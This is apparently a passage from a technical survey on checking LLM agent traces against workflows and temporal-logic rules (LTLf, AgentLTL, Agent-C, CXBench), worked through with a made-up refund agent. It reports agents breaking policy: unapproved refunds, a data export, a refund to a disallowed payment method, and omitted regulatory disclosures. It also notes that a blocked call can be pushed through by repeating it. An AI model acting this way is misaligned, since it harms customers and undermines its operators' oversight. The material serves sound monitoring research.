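A net is safe if no place ever holds more than one token, and it is sound if, roughly, every run can finish properly. In a free-choice net, any two transitions share either all of their input places or none. A process tree builds a workflow by nesting blocks for sequence, choice, loops and parallel branches. Polynomial problems remain manageable as they grow. No known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case, and experts believe PSPACE-complete problems are even harder.

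The refund workflow is an easy case because it is a process tree with unique names and never has more than two tokens. The problem becomes hard when parallel branches contain the same activity names. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove this with a puzzle that interleaves the letters of several words, such as PETRI, TURING and GOEDEL. Checking whether a given string is such a mixture is NP-complete in general, because an R or an E could have come from more than one word.

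A run with several sub-agents can present the same problem. If five of them work in parallel and all call a tool named "search", a program given only the tool names has to infer which branch each call belongs to. The parent spans in the record already identify the branch. Including the sub-agent's name in the activity, as in "agent 3: search", makes that inference unnecessary and prevents an alignment from attributing one sub-agent's work to another.

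For an agent run, the number of states is a better guide to alignment time than the length of the trace. A trace of 50 tool calls has 51 positions, so its product with the refund net has 408 states, a small number for a computer. If the workflow had ten parallel checks instead of two, it would have 1,028 markings and the product would have about 52,000 states. With twenty parallel checks, the product would have more than 53 million. A* visits only some of these states, but it visits more when the trace has many deviations, and most of all when the steps are in the wrong order and the estimates are poor. A long run of a nearly sequential workflow can therefore take less time to check than a shorter, disorderly run of a workflow with many parallel branches.

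Several methods reduce the work of computing alignments. Schwanen and van der Aalst note that for well-behaved free-choice nets, a program could find alignments by mixed-integer linear programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For process trees without parallel branches, an ordinary linear program is enough, which computers can solve efficiently. Reißner and colleagues merge the traces of a log into one automaton, so that a program aligns a shared beginning, such as a b c e in T1 and T2, only once. They also split a workflow with parallel branches into parts without any and recombine the results. On 40 real logs, earlier methods took more than ten seconds for about a quarter of them. The two techniques together were faster in the vast majority of cases, by up to about a factor of ten, but the recombined alignments are not always optimal. Sharing beginnings will help less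 when agents' routes differ from the first few calls onward.

*A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* (2024) cuts a long trace into pieces and aligns them one after the other. Any such method can make an early choice that later events show to be wrong. For example, suppose the first piece of the run that pays the refund, gets approval and pays again ends after the first payment. Treating the refund as added or the approval as missing has the same cost, 1. If the program chooses the missing approval, it then has to treat the real approval and the second payment as added steps, which brings the total cost to 3, while the optimal alignment of the whole trace has a cost of 1.

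Checking an agent while it works raises the same ambiguity. An ordinary alignment treats the run as finished, so after a b c it would report three steps as missing that the agent has not reached yet. *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) recommends prefix-alignments for unfinished cases. These match the events so far with the beginning of some allowed run and add no cost for the steps still to come. The cost is 0 after a b c and 1 after a b c e, which is how both T1 and T2 begin.

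## How can rules check a trace without a complete plan?

Token replay and alignments compare a trace with a workflow that describes complete runs, so any route missing from the workflow, such as declining a refund, counts as a deviation. With declarative rules, the analyst writes down only what a run must or must not do, and the agent may do anything else.

Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, call models such as Petri nets closed because they allow only the runs that someone foresaw. They call sets of rules open. Under the single rule "approval before any refund", the refund agent may check the stock first, look up the order five times, ask the customer a question or decline the refund. It may also export the customer's record, as in T4, because no rule forbids it. With an open model, the shop therefore needs a rule for everything it wants to prevent.

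### Declare and LTLf

Declare is the best-known language for such rules. In *DECLARE* (2007), Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented a prototype workflow system in which users describe a process by its constraints. They considered traditional workflow systems too inflexible for loosely structured work.

Declare consists of templates, which are rule patterns with blanks for the activity names. Di Ciccio and Montali list 18 of them. Filling in approval (d), refund (e) and notification (f) gives four rules for the shop:

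| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Existence(d) | the agent gets approval at least once | F d |
| Precedence(d, e) | no refund comes before an approval | (¬e U d) ∨ G ¬e |
| Response(e, f) | a notification follows every refund | G(e → F f) |
| AtMostOne(e) | the agent issues at most one refund | ¬F(e ∧ X F e) |

The formulas are in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace has positions 1 to n with one activity at each, and a formula holds or fails at each position:

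- d holds at position i if the event there is d.
- X φ ("next") holds at i if there is a position i + 1 and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds at i if φ holds at i and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, either i itself or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to just before j.

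The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 1.

T2, the run with the late approval, is a b c e d f. The first half of the precedence formula, ¬e U d, allows no refund until an approval occurs. T2 fails this half because its refund is at position 4 and its approval at position 5. The second half, G ¬e, holds only for runs without a refund, so T2 fails it too and breaks the rule. A run that correctly declines a refund satisfies the second half and passes.

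In AtMostOne, e ∧ X F e means "a refund here and another one later". The outer F means that this holds somewhere in the trace, and ¬ forbids it.

The older logic LTL has the same operators but describes systems that never stop, which can change what a formula means. In LTL, G F f requires notifications to keep occurring forever. On a finite trace, F f must also hold at the last position, where no later events remain, so G F f means that the run ends with a notification.

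Di Ciccio and Montali also point out that X φ is false at the last position of a trace, whatever φ is, because there is no next position. A rule against two refunds in a row must therefore be written as G(e → ¬X e), where e is a refund. The similar-looking G(e → X ¬e) would also reject every run that ends with a refund.

Agent runs also end, so LTLf suits them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses LTLf to define when an agent's plan is safe, because a plan is a finite sequence.

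### How a rule becomes an automaton

A program can turn any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The automaton for Precedence(d, e) has three states and starts in "waiting":

| Current state | After an approval (d) | After a refund (e) | After any other event | If the trace ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
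| waiting | approved | broken | waiting | rule holds |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | rule holds |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | rule fails |

On T2, the events a, b and c leave the automaton in "waiting". The refund then moves it to "broken", and the later approval cannot move it out. A rejecting state with no exit, like this one, is called a trap state. On T0, the approval comes first and moves the automaton to "approved", where a refund has no effect.

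The other three automata are just as small. Existence(d) has one state for "no approval yet" and one for "approval found", and only the second accepts. For Response(e, f), a refund moves the automaton to "notification pending" and a notification moves it back, and the run must end with no notification pending. AtMostOne(e) has separate states for no refund, one refund and more than one.

Each event moves each rule's automaton by one step, so checking 64 events against five rules takes 320 steps, regardless of the workflow or how badly the agent behaved. Unlike alignment, this method requires no search for the best explanation.

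### Five rules for the refund agent

T4 needs a fifth rule, "only listed tools", which is G(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e ∨ f). It isn't among the 18 templates, but LTLf can express it easily. The five rules give these results:

| Rule | T1: no approval | T2: late approval | T3: two refunds | T4: data export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence(d) | broken | holds | holds | holds |
| Precedence(d, e) | broken | broken | holds | holds |
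| Response(e, f) | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| AtMostOne(e) | holds | holds | broken | holds |
| only listed tools | holds | holds | holds | broken |

T0 satisfies all five, as does the run that checks the stock first.

The rules distinguish a skipped approval, which breaks Existence and Precedence, from a late one, which breaks only Precedence. Checking them leaves no ties to resolve, whereas T2 has two optimal alignments. The run that pays, gets approval and pays again breaks Precedence and AtMostOne, so the rules also distinguish it from T3. The run that looks at the stock twice breaks no rule because none covers that repetition.

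The main weakness of this approach is that a trace can satisfy every rule and still skip expected steps. The trace d e f satisfies all five rules, although the agent never looked up the order, checked its eligibility or checked the stock. An alignment with the refund net would show these three skipped steps.

Similar templates can also give different results for the same trace. T3 satisfies Precedence because one approval is enough for all later refunds, and it satisfies Response because one notification is enough for all earlier refunds. T3 violates the stricter template AlternatePrecedence(d, e), which requires a new approval between any two refunds.

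In a chat about two orders, this stricter rule allows a second refund after a new approval, whereas AtMostOne(e) would wrongly forbid it. But if the agent gets both approvals first and then issues both refunds, the trace is d d e e. This breaks the rule because there is no new approval between the refunds, even though the agent had approval for each order. To avoid this false deviation, the rule has to include order numbers.

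### Rules that hold vacuously and rules that conflict

A rule can hold simply because the activity it concerns never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Precedence, Response and AtMostOne all hold this way in a run without refunds. If the agent looks up the order and then stops, its trace, a, satisfies four of the five rules, the same number as T2, T3 and T4.

Vacuous passes can make a serious fault look rare. Suppose the agent issues a refund in only ten of 1,000 runs, each time without approval. The precedence rule that approval must come before a refund then holds in 99% of all runs but in none of the ten with a refund. An analyst should report violations as a share of the runs that triggered the rule.

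In an example from *AgentLTL* on question answering about software projects, one rule requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in some tool output. A refusal passes because it contains none of these. When a stricter prompt told the agent to answer from retrieved evidence or refuse, the pass rate for the model Gemma-4-31B rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the gain came from refusals, and only 3.4% of answers were both correct and passing.

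Existence(d) prevents some vacuous passes, but it also flags a correctly declined refund. The template RespondedExistence(e, d) would be better here because it requires an approval somewhere in the run only if there is a refund. T1 still breaks it, and a declined order doesn't. An agent that never refunds anyone would still pass. To catch that, the shop needs a rule such as "if the eligibility check succeeds, a refund follows", which depends on the result of a call as well as its name.

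Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the accounts department wants a refund number on every approval form and adds Precedence(e, d), so that no approval comes before a refund. Combined with Precedence(d, e), neither can come first, so neither can happen. If the set also includes Existence(d), no trace satisfies all the rules. Without Existence(d), a trace complies only if it contains neither an approval nor a refund, and runs with neither would not reveal the contradiction.

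A program can find such conflicts before any run. It combines the automata into a product automaton, which tracks all their states at once, and checks whether any sequence of events leads to a state that they all accept. Separate automata are better for diagnosis because the product alone does not show which rule a trace broke.

### Translating the refund net into rules

A set of rules can also be as strict as a Petri net. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) write a whole travel-expense process as 18 formulas. Several use the "next" operator, so that, for example, a traveller's submission must lead directly to the choice between customer-facing and internal travel.

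Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, found a general way to translate a net. It works for any safe and sound workflow net and produces one rule per place. For the refund net, the rules are:

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| start | AtMostOne(a) |
| p1 | AlternatePrecedence(a, b) |
| p2 | AlternatePrecedence(a, c) |
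| p3 | AlternatePrecedence(b, d) |
| p4 | AlternatePrecedence(c, d) |
| p5 | AlternatePrecedence(d, e) |
| p6 | AlternatePrecedence(e, f) |
| end | End(f) |

The idea follows from how tokens move. Place p5 gets a token when approval fires and loses it when the refund fires. A refund is therefore possible only if there has been an approval since the last refund, which is what AlternatePrecedence(d, e) requires. The general formula for AlternatePrecedence(y, x) is

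G(x → Y(¬x S y))

Y ("yesterday") and S ("since") are the past-time counterparts of "next" and "until". Every x must be preceded by a y, with no other x in between.

Barbaro and colleagues prove that a trace satisfies the rules exactly when it is a run of the net. The eight rules therefore accept only a b c d e f and a c b d e f. The translation stays compact when many steps run in parallel. With ten parallel checks, the refund net would have 1,028 markings but only 24 places, and so 24 rules.

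The eight rules reject the same sequences as the net, but they explain the faults less well than the five rules above. T1, T2 and T3 all break only AlternatePrecedence(d, e), the rule for p5, where token replay found a missing token in all three runs. In replay, the runs differed in their leftover tokens, which have no counterpart in the rules.

The data export in T4 breaks none of the eight rules. The proof covers only traces whose activities all appear in the net, and x does not, so the shop would still need the rule "only listed tools".

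Barbaro and colleagues also tried the translation for diagnosis. They discovered a net from 975 Dutch building-permit cases and translated it into 129 rules, of which 77 were broken by at least one case. Because the net came from the same cases, a broken rule showed where a case departed from the discovered pattern, but not necessarily where anyone broke a regulation.

### AgentLTL: rules about arguments and results

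If the agent gets approval for order 4417 but refunds order 4418, its trace is a b c d e f. The trace satisfies every rule given so far because those rules check only activity names.

*AgentLTL* keeps more of the record. It represents each tool call as a tuple of four parts: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the trace. Its language has the usual temporal operators, along with ready-made conditions on calls:

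- CalledWith: some call to a tool had the given arguments.
- CalledWithResult: some call with the given arguments returned the given result.
- CalledN: the number of calls to a tool equals, exceeds or stays below a given number.
- Before: the first call to one tool precedes the first call to another.
- InOrder: the listed calls occur in this order, possibly with other calls in between.
- BranchCalled: the run contains the prescribed tool and not the forbidden one.

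Developers can add their own true-or-false functions for anything else.

The language also has quantifiers, which apply a rule to every value in a list. The checker extracts the list from the trace, so it is always finite, then substitutes each value into the rule and tests the result. A rule for the refund agent could be

∀o ∈ refunded orders: CalledWith(request_approval, {order: o})

In the run with the mixed-up orders, the list contains only 4418. No approval call has that number, so the rule fails. In the chat about two orders, the checker tests the rule once for 4417 and once for 4418, however the agent interleaved them. The rule requires only that each order has an approval, so the shop would need a custom function to check that the approval came first.

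Before(d, e) resembles Declare's Precedence(d, e) but is false if either call is missing. A correctly declined refund therefore satisfies Precedence but fails Before. Anyone translating rules between the two languages has to account for this difference.

Another problem is that the formal definition evaluates ready-made conditions over the whole trace, wherever they appear in a formula. Taken literally, "always, if a refund is called, a notification is eventually called" would hold even if the notification came before the refund. Conditions such as Before and InOrder avoid this problem because they compare positions themselves.

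For its benchmark, *AgentLTL* generates rules from a gold trace and sorts them into six layers. Each rule has the weight of its layer:

| Layer | What its rules check | Possible refund example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | choice of branch | refund the order, do not decline it | 2.0 |
| 2 | arguments taken from the prompt | look up the order the customer named | 1.5 |
| 3 | order of the whole sequence | a b c d e f | 4.0 |
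| 4 | order of pairs of calls | approval before refund | 3.0 |
| 5 | number of calls | exactly one refund | 3.0 |
| 6 | exact arguments, including computed values | refund the correct amount | 1.0 |

Layers 3 to 5 carry about 73% of the total weight, and the models in the benchmark most often broke the ordering rules of layer 3. Layer 6 has a low weight so that one early calculation error cannot ruin the score.

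Rules generated from a gold trace are as strict as the trace itself, so the run that checks the stock first would break the layer 3 rule. This is less of a problem in the benchmark, where the procedures specify the order of steps, than it would be in the shop.

### The compliance score

The compliance score in *AgentLTL* is one minus the weighted share of broken rules:

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

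If the five refund rules have equal weight, T1 scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 because it breaks two of them. T2, T3 and T4 each break one and score 0.8.

T1 has the lowest score because two of the five rules mention approval. If the shop replaced those two with a single rule, T1 would score the same as the others. Overlapping rules penalise one mistake twice, and rules that nobody is likely to break raise every score. Adding 95 easy rules to the five would raise T1's score to 0.98.

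A rule is also either broken or not. An agent that pays a customer fifty times gets 0.8, as T3 does for paying twice.

Weights are easier to use with rules than in an alignment, where they can change which deviations the program reports. The checker applies them only after it has decided which rules the trace broke. If Precedence has a weight of 5 and the other rules have 1, T1 falls to 0.33 and T2 to 0.44. But T3 and T4 rise to 0.89, because the rules they broke now make up a smaller share of the total weight. A shop that worries about double payments would have to raise the weight of AtMostOne too.

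### Agent-C: order, arguments and state in one rule

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed Agent-C, which can require an earlier call and compare its arguments with those of the later call in a single rule. For the refund agent, such a rule could be

Before(refund(order = o₁), True, request_approval(order = o₂), o₁ = o₂)

The later call comes first in this notation. "True" means that the rule applies to every refund, and the last part requires the two order numbers to match. The last part can also refer to the output of the earlier call, for example to require that the manager granted the approval. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic: for every time t with a refund, there is an earlier time t′ with an approval request for the same order.

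After works the same way for a call that must come later, such as closing a file after opening it. Seq requires both calls to occur, in order. A run without refunds therefore satisfies Before and After, because nothing triggers them, but fails Seq.

Kamath and colleagues suggest building longer sequences by joining Seq rules for every pair of calls, but a trace can pass every pairwise rule without containing the full sequence. Suppose the shop wants the eligibility check (b), the approval (d) and the refund (e) in that order. In the trace a d b e d f, b comes before the second d, the first d comes before e, and b comes before e, so the trace passes all three pairwise rules. It doesn't contain b, d and e in sequence, because the only approval before the refund came before the eligibility check. InOrder in *AgentLTL* would reject this trace.

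Agent-C can also check facts outside the trace. In one of Kamath and colleagues' test cases, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to PayPal. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal. The agent's calls may not show how the customer paid, so the rule uses a read-only function, supplied by the tool's developer, to compare the proposed payment method with the one recorded for the order.

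The printed rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", but the policy requires a gift card that already exists. Unless the refund tool itself checks that the card exists, a run could satisfy the rule and still break the policy.

Agent-C tests each proposed call before the runtime executes it. On a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, this raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. A system that blocks every call that breaks its rules should reach 100%, so the share of tasks that the agents completed within the policy is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

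### Verdicts on unfinished runs

After a b c e, no later event can repair Precedence(d, e), so a runtime could block the refund immediately in both T1 and T2. Existence(d) is also unmet at that point, but an approval may still come, as it does in T2, so a violation can't be confirmed until the run ends. *AgentLTL* therefore enforces during a run only the rules that can be permanently broken before it ends, and checks the rest afterwards. In its block-and-warn setting, the runtime withholds an offending call and warns the model, but executes the call if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. This setting raised average compliance for five of seven models and lowered it slightly for the other two. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. A harsher setting, which ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule, lowered compliance for three models. Block-and-warn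 would be too lenient for payments, since the refund agent could issue an unapproved refund by immediately repeating the blocked call.

### The three techniques side by side

In the table below, the replay and alignment scores use the refund net, and the last column uses the five equally weighted rules. The scores measure different things (tokens, moves and broken rules), so they are comparable only within a column.

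| Trace | Token replay | Alignment | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: no approval | token missing from p5, left over in p3 and p4 (0.774) | approval skipped (0.909) | approval missing, refund without earlier approval (0.6) |
| T2: late approval | token missing from p5, left over in p5 (0.875) | refund too early or approval too late (0.833) | refund without earlier approval (0.8) |
| T3: two refunds | token missing from p5, left over in p6 (0.889) | one refund added (0.923) | more than one refund (0.8) |
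| T4: data export | no deviation (1) | export added (0.923) | unlisted tool (0.8) |

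## What have such checks found in the runs of language-model agents?

The refund agent is a made-up example, but researchers have run similar checks on working agents that repair software, query databases and serve simulated bank customers. They found skipped or misplaced steps in each kind of agent. The reported rates depend heavily on the scoring, because some studies give partial credit and others fail a run for breaking a single rule.

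### Scoring a coding agent against its plan

Liu and colleagues used the phase labels described earlier (N for navigation, R for reproduction, P for patching and V for validation) to check whether SWE-agent follows the plan in its own prompt. They ran it with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding. The agent worked on 497 bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. There were eight versions of the prompt:

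- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without R
- the plan without V
- the plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
- the plan with P before R
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

The study covers 21,120 runs. Liu and colleagues do not break this total down, but it equals 528 bugs × 4 models × 10 runs. The 10 runs may be three with the standard plan and one with each of the other seven versions.

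They score each run with three measures. For a plan with m phases:

- coverage = (planned phases that occur in the run) / m
- order = (longest series of planned phases that first occur in the planned order) / m
- fidelity = m / (m + kinds of unplanned phase that occur in the run)

The total is the geometric mean of the three:

total = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent worked on reproduction in steps 1 to 4, navigated the code in steps 5 to 7, first patched at step 8 and first validated at step 10. In plan order (N, R, P, V), these phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (the longest selection of these numbers that rises from left to right) has three members, such as 1, 8, 10, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage and fidelity are both 1, and the total is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

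In another run, the agent navigated for three steps, patched the code and submitted the result. It skipped reproduction and validation, so its coverage and order scores are both 2/4, and its total is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63. Neither run fixed its bug. Skipping a phase lowers two of the three measures, coverage and order, while moving a phase lowers only order. A single skipped phase therefore gives a total of 0.83, and a single moved phase gives 0.91.

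The order score is closely related to an alignment. Deleting all repeats from the first run leaves R N P V. An optimal alignment of this sequence with the plan has three synchronous moves, which matches the length of the longest increasing subsequence, plus a log move and a model move for the misplaced phase.

Ignoring repeats can hide an unvalidated patch. The run N R P V P scores 1 because it contains all four phases and no others, and their first occurrences are in the right order. But the agent changed the code again after its last test and submitted a patch it had never validated. The declarative rule "a validation follows every patch", G(P → F V), would catch this, because no V follows the last P. Fidelity similarly counts only the kinds of unplanned phase, so fifty unplanned test runs lower it no more than one does.

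The labels also limit what the order score can detect. The program labels a new test R if it comes before the first patch (P) and V if it comes after, so neither can be out of order relative to that patch. Under the standard plan, only navigation can be out of order, and any other loss in the order score repeats a loss already counted in coverage.

### Which phases the agents skipped and added

These are the average scores on SWE-bench Verified when the prompt repeated the plan every five steps. Scores under the standard plan were similar for three of the models and lower for DeepSeek-V3.

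| Model | Bug | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | solved | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Devstral-small | unsolved | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | solved | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | unsolved | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | solved | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | unsolved | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
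| DeepSeek-R1 | solved | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | unsolved | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Devstral-small went through almost every phase in order but also did things the plan didn't mention, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini also did things outside the plan, and it often skipped reproduction, especially for easier bugs. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but left phases out.

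DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Its coverage of 0.28 in unsolved runs, about one phase in four, suggests that many of those runs ended early. In two of the other settings, Liu and colleagues found that runs stopped after repeated errors because the model wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the runtime could not execute. This happened for 349 of the 497 bugs when the plan lacked the reproduction phase, and for 413 when it asked for a summary. A score that counts missing phases cannot distinguish an agent that chose to skip validation from one that crashed before reaching it.

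The altered plans help to distinguish following instructions from default behavior. Without any plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did the same but often skipped reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug anyway, and Devstral-small's fidelity fell to about 0.55. A high score under the standard plan is therefore partly due to the plan matching what the model does by default.

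Devstral-small also ignored the instruction to patch first and reproduce later. Its order score on solved bugs was 0.75, the score for one misplaced phase out of four. The other models' results in this setting are hard to interpret because, if the usual timing rule still applied, an agent that followed the instruction would have its reproduction test labeled as validation.

Adding phases to the plan worked only for models that already tended to perform them. When the plan included running the project's existing tests at the start and end, Devstral-small's coverage was about 0.95, but DeepSeek-V3's was below 0.60. Liu and colleagues think that the long test output early in the run led DeepSeek-V3 to start fixing the test environment instead of the bug.

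On SWE-bench Pro, plan compliance was 13% lower on average. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in particular spent much of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching, and often never reached validation. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to harder bugs and to a lower chance that the models had seen the solutions in training, but the comparison cannot separate these two explanations. The comparison also includes only 31 of the initial 266 bugs, because they kept only those that at least one of the four models could solve under the standard plan.

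### Did following the plan help?

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely in solved runs than in unsolved ones. Liu and colleagues compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another.

| Model | Higher compliance in | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | solved runs | 0.00001 |
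| DeepSeek-R1 | solved runs | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | solved runs | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | unsolved runs | 0.285 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the two groups. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini could easily be due to chance.

Even the two significant results don't show that following the plan caused success. A crash makes a run skip phases and leaves the bug unsolved, so crashes would produce the pattern seen for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder bugs, which it was less likely to solve, so compliance could look useless or harmful even if it helped.

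Changing the prompt gives better evidence. Every model solved fewer bugs without the plan, and the loss was largest for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models but raised plan compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so the compliance measure did not capture whatever the reminders improved in the other three. Each model also solved some bugs only when it had no plan, but at most 16 of these per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation.

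Results varied widely between runs with the same standard prompt. DeepSeek-R1 had the same result in all three runs for only 287 of the 497 bugs, and GPT-5 mini for 401. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparisons on the bugs with stable results. Reminders still helped, but DeepSeek-V3's apparent gain from being told to patch before reproducing disappeared. It had solved 196 bugs with that order and 191 with the standard plan, but on the stable bugs its success rates were 38.0% and 38.3%, respectively.

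### Right calls in the wrong order

An agent can complete each broad phase of a coding plan in many ways. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez tested procedures that specify every call. One procedure asks the agent to get a list of numbers, send each even number to tool_b and each odd number to tool_c, and pass all the results to tool_d, which adds them up. Each model ran twelve procedures at each of five levels of difficulty, six times each, for a total of 360 runs per model. The correct traces had 2 to 50 calls. In the baseline, the agents worked without interference, and the checker tested the rules afterwards.

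| Model | Whole order | Pairs in order | Call counts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 56% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 33% |

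The first three numeric columns are pass rates for different kinds of rule. A run passes the whole-order rule only if it contains the entire correct sequence of calls, possibly with other calls in between. A run with one missing or misplaced call fails, even if the procedure has 50 calls. The call-count rules are less strict because each covers a single tool, so a run with one wrong count can still pass the others.

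This difference in strictness does not fully explain the gap between order and counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro broke the whole-order rule in 85% of its runs but failed only 5% of its count checks. The benchmark has eight tools, so even if every run had a count check for each tool, the model would average 0.4 wrong counts per run, and at most 40% of its runs could contain one. So in at least 45% of its runs, the model must have called every tool the right number of times but in the wrong order.

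Nevertheless, 94% of its answers were correct. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that part of the explanation is batching, in which a model requests several calls at once. For the list 8, 3, 6, the procedure requires b c b d. A model that groups its calls by tool would produce b b c d, which has the right number of calls to each tool and leads to the same sum but does not contain the sequence b c b d.

Batching can break the rule even if the model lists the calls in the correct order. *AgentLTL* refers to "step-boundary ordering", which suggests it treats calls from the same step as simultaneous. If so, no call in a batch comes before another, and any rule that requires one to come first will fail. Batching is the paper's interpretation of its results, though, so the share of violations it explains is uncertain.

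The tools do deterministic arithmetic on whole numbers, so swapping two independent calls cannot affect the answer. In a shop, sending the approval request and the payment in one batch could cost money. The tools also have uninformative names such as tool_a, so the models had to rely on the written procedure. A name like request_approval would have hinted at the tool's place in the sequence. The low order rates show that models often depart from a written order, but not how often they would do so with real tools or how much damage it would cause.

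Following the order didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest whole-order rate but gave the right answer in only 43% of its runs. Across all 84 combinations of model and procedure, the correlation between compliance score and correctness was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

In the experiment on software projects mentioned earlier, three models had to find where a function or class was defined. The rule was that every name in the answer must come from a file the agent had read. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B were right about half the time, but none of their correct answers met the rule. In one failed run, an agent using a smaller Qwen model listed three directories, read no files and gave a plausible but wrong location.

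The rule can be too strict, because seeing a path in a directory listing does not count as reading the file, and one unsupported name fails the whole answer. But a language model that judged the same traces was even stricter, rating only 6.4% of the answers as fully supported, compared with 20.9% under the rule.

### Completed requests with missing disclosures

*CXBench* tests whether customer-service agents both complete requests and follow regulations. Its 120 tasks come from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, with a language model playing the customer. Seven models attempted each task once, giving 840 runs. An outcome check covers the final business records, and a separate process check covers the conversation and tool calls.

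In one banking task, a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, the bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without giving this notice, and the bank's records will be the same whether or not it does. The process check therefore looks for the notice in the conversation, before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft.

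Of the 840 runs, 582 (69%) passed the outcome check, but only 116 (14%) also passed the process check. The other 466 achieved the right outcome but broke at least one process rule, and *CXBench* calls these false-passes.

| Model | Outcome passed | Both passed | False-passes among outcome passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5.1 | 93 of 120 | 26 | 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 77 of 120 | 25 | 68% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 74 of 120 | 18 | 76% |
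| qwen3.6-plus | 85 of 120 | 18 | 79% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 93 of 120 | 16 | 83% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 85 of 120 | 10 | 88% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 75 of 120 | 3 | 96% |

The models glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash tied for the most correct outcomes, with 93 each, but glm-5.1 passed both checks ten more times. However, only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant, so most of the gaps are too small to support a ranking.

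The difference between the two checks was largest in banking, where 132 of 140 runs had the right outcome but only 8 passed both checks. In healthcare, only 19 of 140 runs had the right outcome, and 3 passed both checks.

Fixed rules about event order, tool permissions and confirmed data caught 137 of the 466 false-passes. One ordering rule for insurance tasks accounted for 47 of them. A language model acting as judge flagged the remaining 329 for violating requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises. Most of these violations would not show up in an event log that contained only tool names, because the evidence is in what the agent told the customer.

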